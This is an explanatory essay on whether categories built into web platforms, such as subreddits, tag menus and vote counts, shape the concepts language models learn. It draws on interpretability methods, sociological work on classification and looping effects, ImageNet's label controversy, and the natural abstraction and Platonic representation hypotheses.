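# How human categorization schemes in web data shape the concepts language models learn

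## Platform categories and the concepts inside language models

A platform category is a class that a website's design offers to users or imposes on what they write. Reddit divides its posts among boards called subreddits, and many boards require authors to pick a tag from a menu. Fiction archives have genre fields, dating sites have identity options, and most forums have votes or reaction buttons. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote within such categories. Researchers disagree about whether models learn to divide the world into the same categories as a result.

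A concept here is whatever a model treats as one kind of thing. The signs of a concept are that the model represents its members similarly and infers other properties from membership. For example, given text saying that an unfamiliar animal is a bird, the model predicts that it lays eggs.

The question bears on values because developers guide models with ordinary value words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, deliberately does not begin by defining goodness, virtue or wisdom. When Anthropic uses an ethical term there without further explanation, it means the term to "signify whatever it normally does when used in that context", and it expects Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default", because Claude was trained on so much human text. This approach is sensible, since people manage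 to be decent without settling the definitions either, but it relies heavily on the concepts the model already has. If upvote counts have shaped a model's concept of kindness, an instruction to be kind will activate that concept.

### How a model learns from text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.2. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining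 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76% of them from ordinary web pages. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage used 50 or 100 billion to help the models handle long documents.

During pretraining, a model forms a concept, such as a genre or a kind act, if it helps with prediction, without being given a definition. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that frustrated customers phrase things differently from satisfied ones, so a model that represents frustration will predict a customer's next line better.

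Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples. Fine-tuning turns a program that continues documents into one that answers as a particular character, the assistant. Developers cannot write an example for every situation, and Sofroniew and colleagues point out that where there is none, the model relies on what it learned about people in pretraining. Concepts from web text can therefore remain in the finished model even if no fine-tuning example mentions them.

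Reward-based training works from judgments of better and worse. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, to agree with the comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, use the standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

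r(A) is the score of answer A. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. Once the scores predict people's choices well, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with 150,000 pairs. Judgments can also come from the language model itself. Fortune (2026) described how Anthropic has Claude criticize and revise its own answers using the constitution's principles, so the judgments depend partly on concepts the model already has.

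### Three routes from a website to a model

A platform category can reach a model as words in the training text, as a rule developers use to choose which pages to keep, or as a signal of which answers are better. For example, the categories attached to a single forum post could reach a model in all three ways.

Suppose a user of r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit for plain explanations, asks why friends think it fair to split a restaurant bill equally when one of them had only soup. The tag menu in this invented case has no entry for ethics, so the user picks "Economics". The post gets 40 upvotes and three answers. The first answer, posted at noon, explains that equal splitting saves trouble and evens out over many dinners, and it gets 31 upvotes. The second, posted at one o'clock, carefully explains how the custom can be hard on poorer friends, and it gets 3. The third, posted at two o'clock,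 is a joke about soup, and it gets 63.

Developers often strip tags along with menus when they convert a page to plain text. If the tag "Economics" remains, it appears a few words away from "fair", and the model learns to expect one word slightly more often near the other. A single post has no measurable effect, but a hundred thousand questions about fairness filed under "Economics" might. Even if the tag is removed, it can still have influenced the wording of the questions and answers. A user who has just chosen "Economics" may phrase the question in terms of cost, and people who browse that tag may like to answer in those terms.

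Vote counts can affect a language model even when they are not in its training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on training data, built a small classifier to score web pages for quality. Some of its "good" examples came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, with each question joined to its top-voted answer. The soup thread would qualify because its question has a non-negative score, its best answer has at least 5 points, and it has at least three comments. The classifier would therefore learn from the question and the joke as an example of good text. Web pages that resemble such threads are then more likely to enter the training set, so the votes on the joke slightly change which other pages a model is trained on.

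Subreddits can also be used to select training data. Ettinger and colleagues chose academically relevant subreddits and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite their posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. These questions made up 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage. The way Reddit's users divided topics into subreddits therefore helped determine what the questions cover, even though the questions show no trace of Reddit.

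Votes also become preference data. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the Stanford Human Preferences dataset holds 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits. A comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still scored higher, because earlier comments have longer to collect votes. By this rule the quip beats both of its rivals, but the noon explanation and the one o'clock paragraph don't form a pair, because the explanation scored higher but was posted first. Wang and colleagues randomly draw two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and label the higher one as better, which would also put the explanation above the careful paragraph. They built about 15 million such pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and used the resulting model in the Qwen team's own training.

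*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) uses an older recipe. It scores an answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and adds 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer. The quip gets log₂ 64 = 6, the explanation log₂ 32 = 5 and the careful paragraph log₂ 4 = 2. If the soup question had appeared on a site with an "accept" button and the asker had accepted the explanation, the explanation's score would have risen to 6, tying with the quip. Acceptance adds about as much to the score as doubling the votes. The formula therefore combines one person's satisfied curiosity and a crowd's amusement into a single number, even though they are different things.

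Most pipelines then discard even the vote counts. Developers usually reduce a ranking to a chosen and a rejected answer, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), which lists among the field's presumptions that such pairs can serve as a basis for human values. The quip leads the explanation by 32 votes and the careful paragraph by 60, but developers record both simply as wins. Nobody recorded whether voters liked the quip because it was true, short or well timed.

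These routes would affect a model differently. When a category's name appears in the training text, the model can learn the category by that name. A page filter would skew the overall mix of text without labeling the skew. Preference pairs come late in training and affect which answers the model gives, so they might change how often it is witty about fairness without changing its concept of fairness. Developers can also do without forum votes at this stage. For example, about 30,000 of the 150,000 pairs in *Alignment Pretraining* come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

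### How researchers measure concepts

The simplest place to look for a category's trace is the text. Co-occurrence, in the definition that *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses, is how frequently two tokens appear within a shared window of text. Raw counts mislead, because common words turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed frequency with what chance would give:

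PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If "fair" appears in 2,000 of a million windows of text and "economics" appears in 5,000, we would expect them to share about 0.002 × 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 10 windows by chance. If they share 80, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log₂ 8 = 3. A PMI of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often.

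*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses a close relative of PMI, the difference between the observed and chance frequencies divided by their average. In the example, this is (80 − 10) / 45, or about 1.56, while PMI with natural logarithms is 2.08. The two measures are close only when the ratio of observed to chance frequency is near 1. This measure is useful because word2vec, an older method, represents each word as a list of numbers that can be computed from a table of these values. If a website's tags change which words appear near each other, the lists therefore change in a way that can be calculated.

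Modern language models are harder to interpret. For each token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a property of the text. Suppose, for simplicity, that each list has only two numbers, and that activations average (4, 5) for texts about kind acts and (1, 1) for texts of all sorts. Subtracting gives (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. Projecting a new sentence onto this direction means multiplying its activations by the matching entries of the direction and adding the results. A sentence with activations (6, 3) scores 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.0, and one with (2, 1) scores 2.0.

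A probe turns this into a classifier by adding a cut-off. On the same scale, the kind texts average 6.4 and the mixed texts 1.4, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 3.9, would classify the sentence at 6.0 as kind and the one at 2.0 as not kind. (Many probes fit the direction to the labels statistically instead of subtracting averages, but the readout is the same.) A working probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it or whether the model's own boundary would match the one in the researcher's labels.

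Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and observes the output. Adding 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) to the sentence at (2, 1) moves it to (5, 5), where its projection onto the direction is 7.0. If the model's continuation is then kinder, the direction has some effect on what the model writes.

Sofroniew and colleagues did this at full scale with emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories for each word on each of 100 topics. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations from its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. Then they had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which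 are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583. Activities that projected strongly onto the "blissful" direction tended to rate higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that projected strongly onto "hostile" tended to rate lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

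That is good evidence that the directions affect the model's choices. It is weaker evidence that the model sorts emotions into these 171 kinds on its own, because the researchers supplied the list. They say a similar method could extract many other concepts.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features without supplying labels in advance. It is a second network that learns a large set of directions and is trained to rebuild every activation from as few of them as possible. For example, the activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) plus 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If activations along that last direction are common, the network does better to learn (0.6, 0.8), because it can then rebuild them from one direction instead of two. After training, a person or another model reads the texts on which a direction is strongest and labels it.

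Researchers still use sparse autoencoders but have scaled back some of their aims for the method. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. By December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term plan of taking whole models apart into interpretable components and toward present-day safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team by December 2025. It would be unwise to treat the features from a sparse autoencoder as a complete list of a model's concepts.

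### What "distortion" requires

A model's concept of fairness may differ from a person's for many reasons. Calling the difference a distortion by a platform requires a standard, a measured gap between the model's concept and that standard, and a reason to think the platform's category scheme caused the gap.

Survey answers are the most obvious standard. One could ask a thousand people and a model about the soup case. If 40% of the people called the equal split fair, and the model called it fair in 90% of its answers, the gap would be 50 percentage points. With a survey, we know whose concept we are measuring. But a survey also limits people to a fixed set of answers, and a sample from one country is weak evidence about another. A developer also may not want the model to match the majority.

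Usage outside the platform comes closer to what Askell and colleagues ask for, since they appeal to what words normally mean. To test against it, one would compare how "fair" is used on Reddit with how it is used in novels, court rulings or letters, perhaps by PMI, and see which of these the model resembles. But "normally" doesn't pick out a single context, since people normally use the word on forums too. Text outside the platform has also been sorted, by publishers and libraries. And the longer people use large platforms, the more the language of those platforms spreads into everyday speech, which makes outside usage a less independent comparison.

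The clearest test of a label is a case where it doesn't match the thing it describes. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a page classifier built like the one in *DataComp-LM*. Many pages that the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well formed and informative, and many that it gave 100% were plainly noise. Anyone can see these errors by reading the pages, without a survey.

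Wang and colleagues applied the same standard to votes. They trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 preference pairs from a different forum, then had each version choose between a right and a wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%. The version trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 62.1%, the Reddit version 59.4% and the Quora version 57.7%, so what voters reward and what is correct overlap only loosely in these models. But ArmoRM, an existing open-source preference model run for comparison, scored only 64.3%, so most of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of the questions or the size of the models. The differences between the forums are better evidence about the data, because the starting model and the number of pairs were the same, although the forums differ in their subjects and users as well as in how people vote.

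There is no answer key for kindness or fairness. Researchers can still write test cases, such as a blunt message that spares someone a disaster or a gentle one that talks someone into it, and most readers will agree about the clearest of these. For other cases, the only evidence comes from surveys and how people use the words elsewhere.

The best evidence that a category scheme caused a model's errors comes from an experiment that changes only the scheme, such as training two models on the same text, one with the tags and one without. Researchers who lack the money or access for that can look for weaker evidence in the pattern of the errors. If a model treats fairness as a matter of cost only on the sorts of questions that a forum files under "Economics", the forum's categories are a plausible cause. An error that appears on every sort of question could come from almost anything in the training.

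### Three views

One view is that models inherit platform categories. Websites sort what people write, developers reuse the sorting, and the classes become concepts inside the model. Another view is that models learn the structure of language and of the world it describes, and would learn much the same concepts if every tag and vote count were removed from the data. A third is that researchers introduce the categories through the word lists, labels and names they use to look inside a model, and then find those same categories there.

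## The view that models inherit the categories platforms built

The idea that classification schemes shape what people later take for granted is older than language models. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how institutions classify diseases, nurses' work and race. They define a classification system as a set of boxes, real or metaphorical, that people put things into to do some kind of work. Ideally, the boxes would follow one consistent principle, never overlap and leave nothing out. Bowker and Star never found a working scheme that met these conditions.

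Their central claim is that such schemes are infrastructure, which people build on and notice only when it fails. As more forms, laws and habits come to depend on a scheme, fewer people remember that somebody chose it. One example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list that doctors and governments use to record illnesses and causes of death. The original list had about 200 diseases because that was the most that would fit on the census sheets of the time. Anyone who later studied those records could count only the diseases on the list.

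A scheme can also change the things it sorts, which Bowker and Star call convergence. Once a film has an X rating, its director has a strong incentive to make it really X-rated. If hospitals record only physical signs and offer only physical treatments, schizophrenia can only turn out to be a chemical imbalance. The description is then accurate because people have changed the world to fit it. The case for inheritance rests mainly on this effect, since a website that sorts people's writing may also change what they write.

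### Race classification in South Africa

Bowker and Star's most extreme case is apartheid. In 1950, South Africa's Population Registration Act required the state to classify everyone by race, and under the Group Areas Act these classifications determined where people could live and work. The four basic groups were Europeans, Asiatics, "coloureds" (the official term for people of mixed race), and "natives" or Bantu (black Africans). The director of the census based the first assignments on the boxes people had checked on their 1951 census returns.

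The law required a sharp definition of race, but nobody had one. At first the board that heard disputed cases ruled out descent and relied on "appearance and general acceptance and repute", presumably because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable African ancestry. Officials felt people's earlobes, studied their profiles and asked whether they slept on the floor or in a bed. Police pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it would stay. One observer estimated that the average investigation took about twelve minutes.

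Bowker and Star see two ways of categorizing here. An Aristotelian category has strict conditions for membership, as a triangle must have three sides. A prototypical category depends on resemblance to a typical example, so a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. The legislators wrote as if races were Aristotelian categories, but officials judged by resemblance, and people in power could switch between the two as it suited them. Neither method could settle some cases. The law had no provision for Lize Venter, a baby abandoned outside a Johannesburg hospital, who had no reputation in any community. Another hospital could not decide whether an unconscious woman belonged in the European or the coloured ward, and put her alone in a side room.

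About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. Appeals took fourteen months on average. In 1968, all 91 people who moved from coloured to white had asked to, and so had all 136 who moved from Bantu to coloured. Only 4 of the 38 people whom officials moved in the opposite direction had asked to be moved.

Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the way a classification scheme twists a life that doesn't fit it. Sandra Laing grew up as the daughter of white parents. In 1966, when she was ten, her white boarding school expelled her because officials had decided she was coloured. She could legally stay with her family only as a registered servant. For two years, while her parents appealed, she put on her school uniform in the mornings and sat at home. They won, and she became white again on paper, but the parents of white children still did not want her in their schools.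 She later lived with a black man and applied to be reclassified again so that they could live together legally.

People also changed how they lived to fit the evidence officials would look for. Attending a coloured school could count as proof of being coloured, so some families used correspondence courses while they waited for a ruling. People who hoped to pass as white switched from Afrikaans to English and joined white associations to build a record of "general acceptance". The files therefore contained evidence that the scheme itself had produced. A forum's tag menu has far less power over people, and a user who dislikes it can leave. The case is good evidence that a scheme can generate its own confirmation, but we can infer little from it about how strongly a website's scheme would do so.

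### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking called a similar process the looping effect. *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* (Tsou, 2025) explains how it works. Experts introduce a classification, such as multiple personality. The people it covers learn what it means and begin to see themselves and behave differently. The original description no longer fits them, so the experts revise it, and people change again in response. Hacking concluded that kinds of people are "moving targets", unlike electrons, which are unaffected by what physicists call them.

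The restaurant bill example shows how a loop could start on a forum. A tag menu that makes people file questions about fairness under "Economics" nudges them to write about cost. Readers who follow that tag upvote the questions about cost, and moderators remove some questions that seem misfiled. The next person with a question about fairness sees which questions did well and writes a similar one. Hacking's account can include the readers and moderators, because he considered the reactions of people around the classified person as well as that person's own.

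Suppose a question-and-answer site adds a menu of topic tags that includes "Economics", and the share of its questions about fairness that mention money rises from 40% to 70%. If a developer strips out every tag before training, 70% of those questions will still mention money. Defenders of the inheritance view can therefore argue that removing the tags does not remove the scheme's effect on what people wrote.

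Tsou objects that Hacking conflated classificatory feedback, in which a classification changes the people it covers, with looping, in which so many people change in the same way that the classification itself needs revising. An HIV diagnosis changes a patient's life but not the virus or which drugs work against it, so doctors can keep their definition and go on making reliable predictions. Tsou extends this, more controversially, to some psychiatric diagnoses. Depression has a common core across cultures, including sadness, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness, but patients in the West more often express it as guilt, and patients in China as headaches or dizziness. Tsou argues that biology keeps the core stable while looping can help create the local variants.

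The objection limits the inheritance view for tags that name something with a basis outside the site. Posts on a forum for diabetics contain much information about diabetes that the site's menu cannot change. But Tsou accepts that looping happened with hysteria and multiple personality, and thinks it more likely where members of a category resemble each other because people imitate stereotypes or adopt roles. Most platform categories are of this sort; nothing biological makes "Economics" posts resemble each other, for example.

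Feedback without looping would also be enough to affect a language model. Once users have changed how they write, revising the menu would not change the text they have already written. Tsou has also argued that purely social categories do not support robust predictions, which suggests where a model's predictions would be worse. A model that had learned from this forum to connect fairness with money would predict the forum's posts well but do worse on a novel or a court ruling.

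This mechanism is plausible, but the argument so far doesn't establish how large its effect is. Comparing the forum with a similar one that never had a menu could help measure it. If mentions of money on the second forum rose from 40% to 50% over the same years, the menu would account for about 20 of the 30 percentage points gained on the first, provided no other change affected only one of the forums.

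### The ImageNet precedent

A similar dispute has already arisen in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team released in 2009 for training programs to recognize objects. As Brown (2025) recounts in *Ethics and AI Classification*, the team took its labels from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid crowdworkers to match photographs to them at about 50 images a minute. Because those words included insults, photographs of people ended up under labels such as "alcoholic" and "crazy".

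The scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to these labels with ImageNet Roulette, which let people upload a picture and see how it would be classified. In 2019, after public criticism, ImageNet's makers removed about 56% of the "Person" category. Twelve graduate students had flagged labels that were offensive in themselves and labels, such as those for religion or sexual orientation, that could offend when misapplied. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues described these changes in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020).

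Crawford replied that deleting the worst labels left the larger system unexamined. ImageNet had separate classes for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", though a photograph of a person doesn't show their academic rank. Brown finds Crawford undecided about whether a better scheme would solve the problem. Some passages in Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) imply that careful redesign could work, but more of them imply that classifying things always distorts them. The second position is too broad to help with the question about platforms, because if every scheme distorts, a distortion in a model is not evidence about websites in particular.

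The precedent also depends on how image classifiers work. A standard classifier has a fixed list of possible answers, and training rewards it for choosing the one that matches the label. If the list contains only "microeconomist" and "basketball player", a photograph of a nurse might get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, because the two must add up to 1. The classifier has the dataset's categories because its designers built them in, and deleting a label before training removes it from the possible answers.

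ImageNet is weak evidence about language model pretraining, which has no fixed list of labels and in which a tag is at most a few tokens among thousands. Text also contains information that photographs lack. A university's web pages explain the difference between an assistant professor and an associate professor, so a model can learn it from them instead of guessing from faces. People also argue about labels in writing, so a model trained on an insult will often be trained on objections to it as well.

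It is better evidence about the stages that use labels. A page filter that takes top-voted answers as examples of good text has a fixed set of classes, and a reward model fitted to votes is trained on fixed labels for which answer won. In both cases, developers adopted a scheme that other people made for another purpose, as ImageNet's team did with WordNet.

### Sociologists on language models

Sociologists have begun to apply these ideas to language models, and much of their attention has gone to fine-tuning. In *Autocompleting inequality*, Zajko (2025) treats fine-tuning as part of a process of social ordering in which pretraining encodes cultural dispositions in the model, human feedback redirects them toward what the developer regards as safe, and users then try to get around the restrictions. Drawing on developers' own documents, Zajko argues that this process reproduces, reshapes and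 flattens social hierarchies, and that commercial pressures matter most in deciding which values prevail. If fine-tuning flattens a hierarchy, the finished model has not simply inherited it. The documents are also better evidence of what developers intended than of what a model learned.

*The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations* looks at the models' output instead. It draws on Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who connected taste to social class, and reports 39 interviews with three chatbots. The chatbots described the tastes and lifestyles of fictional people, such as hairdressers, construction workers and humanities professors, and their descriptions differed by class. The models need not have learned these patterns from a platform's scheme, because people's tastes differ by class offline too, and novels and newspapers describe the differences.

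The same difficulty affects broader claims about inheritance. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues) compares large models to print and internet search, as ways for people to use information that others have accumulated. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) argues that harmful biases follow inevitably from how these models are currently designed. Either claim could be right even if tags and votes had no effect on the models.

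Other work extends Hacking's loop to include the models. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Phillips, Kalvapalle and Kennedy, 2024) argues that generative AI now takes part in making categories, because it can use them competently and influence people through conversation. Two replies to the essay argue that AI differs less from earlier technologies than it supposes. *Social Construction in the Age of AI* (Beyer, 2025) goes further and describes language models as both classifier and classified. If this is right, a website's scheme could outlast the website. A model would learn the scheme from old posts, people would ask the model how to describe their situations, and later models would train on what those people published.

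*Charting Categories as Sociology's Dark Matter*, a conference paper from August 2026, proposes a more systematic approach. It would compare five classification systems, including the US census's racial categories, musical genres and the Linnaean taxonomy of living things. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, would show how people organize each system's categories in writing. Language models would then play the role of institutions facing similar classification problems. This second step assumes that models behave as institutions with such schemes would, which is close to what supporters of the inheritance view still have to show.

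### Four testable claims

The inheritance view is hard to refute when stated broadly. If a model trained without tags resembles one trained with them, a defender can answer that the tags had already shaped the writing. Researchers can address this by comparing sites that cover the same subjects with different menus, or posts from before and after a menu changed. They also need to say in advance what an inherited category would look like. Bowker and Star's cases suggest four things a model might take from a scheme: its boundaries, its level of detail, its defaults and its residual categories.

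A category boundary can separate things that are otherwise much alike. By 1930, according to Bowker and Star, the official classification listed an adult's death by starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide. If a model has inherited a boundary, it should represent two items as less alike when the scheme separates them, even if outsiders see no special difference. Researchers could write ten questions that shift gradually from prices to table manners and compare the model's activations for each neighboring pair. A sudden drop in similarity where one site's moderators change tags would support the claim, especially if a model trained on another site showed no drop there. Researchers could also tell the model that an invented rule applies to the first question, then test whether it applies the rule to the other questions before the boundary but not to those after it. If similarity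 and use of the rule both decline gradually, the model has probably learned the topics but not the boundary.

The level of detail in a categorization scheme often depends on things that have little to do with the subject, such as the size of a census sheet. It can also depend on who benefits. At a health insurance company that Star studied with a colleague, doctors wanted many narrow categories so that they could bill for each procedure, while data entry staff wanted fewer and broader ones. If models inherit a site's level of detail, they should distinguish more kinds of things when the site has more categories. Facebook's long list of gender options, or the tags that fan fiction writers invent, should then lead to finer concepts than a form with two boxes. One could test this by training sparse autoencoders on models from two sites and counting the features for the same subject. The autoencoders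 would have to be the same size, because a larger one tends to split a subject more finely. The claim would fail if a model trained on a site with coarse categories could still distinguish the things within each category as well as people do.

A default is the category a scheme assigns when nothing else settles the question. Under apartheid, people were presumed non-European when the evidence could not show whether they were European. A model that inherited a default would apply it when a text leaves the category open. Suppose a programming forum's form preselects "beginner", and 80% of posts keep that setting, although only 50% of the authors would call themselves beginners. Given a question that doesn't mention experience, a model with the inherited default would treat the asker as a beginner about 80% of the time, while a model that had learned from how authors describe themselves would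 do so closer to 50% of the time. The test works only on a site where these two percentages differ, because otherwise both models would give the same answer.

Residual categories hold whatever a scheme's named categories leave out. The ICD spreads its "not elsewhere classified" entries throughout the list, with none at the top level, to keep uncertainty from concentrating in one disease or place. Many websites instead have a single "Other" tag, and the posts under it may have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else. A model that inherited this category would treat those posts as one kind of thing. To test this, researchers could remove the tags from a set of "Other" posts and from an equally varied set drawn from several named tags, then compare how similarly the model represents the posts within each set. The sets would have to match in post length and writers' experience, because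 hurried newcomers may choose "Other" more often and also write alike. The model might also represent each leftover post as more like the nearest named category, much as South African officials forced people into one of four groups, which would be evidence that it had inherited the scheme's boundaries but not its residual category.

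## The view that models learn the structure of language and the world

A model that predicts text well has to learn the regularities in it, and most of these have little to do with how websites categorize their content. For example, people on different forums describe dogs as barking, flowers as growing on plants, and lenders as wanting their money back. The second view is that these regularities are enough to give a model its concepts.

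The strong version of this view holds that models that predict well learn categories that really exist in the world. The weak version holds that their concepts follow the statistics of words, whatever produced those statistics. Neither version requires people to supply labels, but only the strong one gives a reason to expect a model's concepts to be independent of a platform's categorization scheme.

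### Natural abstractions

In AI safety, the strong version is best known as the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, describes it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. Supporters often add that people use the same abstractions in everyday thought and language. If they are right, a model's concept of a dog will match ours because dogs resemble each other in ways that any efficient learner benefits from tracking.

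The online explainer *Natural Latents* describes what such a concept would contain. Someone who thinks of dogs as a kind of thing wants to track the general properties of dogs separately from the details of any one dog. The ideal summary holds all the information relevant to many dogs and nothing else. It would include that dogs bark, but not that the neighbor's dog has a torn ear.

In *Natural Latents*, a paper on the same idea, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two ideal reasoners who have studied the same environment and make the same predictions about it, but who may explain those predictions with different hidden variables. They prove that certain simple conditions guarantee that one reasoner's variables can be expressed in terms of the other's, and that no more general conditions would guarantee this without further assumptions.

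The theorem gives little reason to expect that models won't learn platform categories. It assumes reasoners who already agree on every prediction, but a model trained on a forum and a model trained on court rulings would not. A language model's environment is also text, which includes the text on platforms. Suppose posts tagged "Economics" share a vocabulary and attract the same kinds of answers. Many posts then carry the same information about the tag, as many dogs carry the same information about dogs, and an efficient learner would keep track of it. The tag would be a natural abstraction of the forum even if it were a poor guide to fairness. Wentworth's research allows for such cases, and AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, includes a discussion of unnatural abstractions in humans.

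### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that existing neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things on a wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, so a network that learns from photographs and one that learns from text should come to represent things in similar ways.

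To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. They listed each item's nearest neighbors in both kinds of model and measured how much the lists overlapped. For example, if a lighthouse's picture and caption each have ten nearest neighbors, and two items appear on both lists, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those of the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that could solve more tasks were also more alike.

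They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions when they can.

The paper also uses an idealized world to work out what networks might be converging on. In this world, events happen one after another, and each has exactly one picture and one description. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from random moments. It represents each observation as a list of numbers and scores a pair by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The network does best when this score equals the pair's PMI plus a constant. Since every picture corresponds to exactly one description, two pictures occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. PMI is therefore the same for pictures and text, so a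 network trained on pictures and one trained on text learn the same similarities.

This derivation brings the strong version close to the weak one, because the shared model of reality is a table of co-occurrences. Colors provide some evidence for the derivation. Huh and colleagues computed similarities between colors from photographs and from language models, and both sets roughly matched how similar the colors look to people.

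The derivation doesn't hold when one medium can express something that the other cannot. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. Fairness and kindness are also hard to show, so photographs provide little independent check on these concepts. A language model has to rely mostly on what people wrote about them, much of it on platforms.

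Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them. That would be an improvement, but an accurate model would still reproduce any skew that a tag menu introduced into people's writing.

### Do models really converge?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes some of the reported convergence between models to how researchers measured it. Several common similarity scores rise as the lists of numbers that networks use to represent their inputs get longer, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. Larger models can therefore appear more alike than smaller ones even when they aren't.

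To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that the captions no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score each time. They set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. If the original score is 0.30 and this threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125. When they reported the best match between layers, they also used the best match from each shuffle.

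Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, a widely used score for overall geometry had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterward the correlation was 0.45, and the score no longer rose systematically with model size. But the correlation for nearest-neighbor agreement stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

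The models agree on neighbors more than chance would predict, but the agreement is limited. Huh and colleagues reported a score of only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and left open whether that is high. Because they compared ten neighbors per item, a score of 0.16 means that the models shared 1.6 of the ten on average. With 1,024 items, unrelated models would share about 0.1 of the ten, for a score of 10 / 1,023, or about 0.01.

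Items can also have the same nearest neighbors in two models even if the models have different categories. Suppose each model places twenty questions about prices in one cluster and twenty about table manners in another, but the clusters nearly touch in the first model and are far apart in the second. Every question could have the same ten nearest neighbors in both models, but the first model might more readily apply what it learned about prices to manners.

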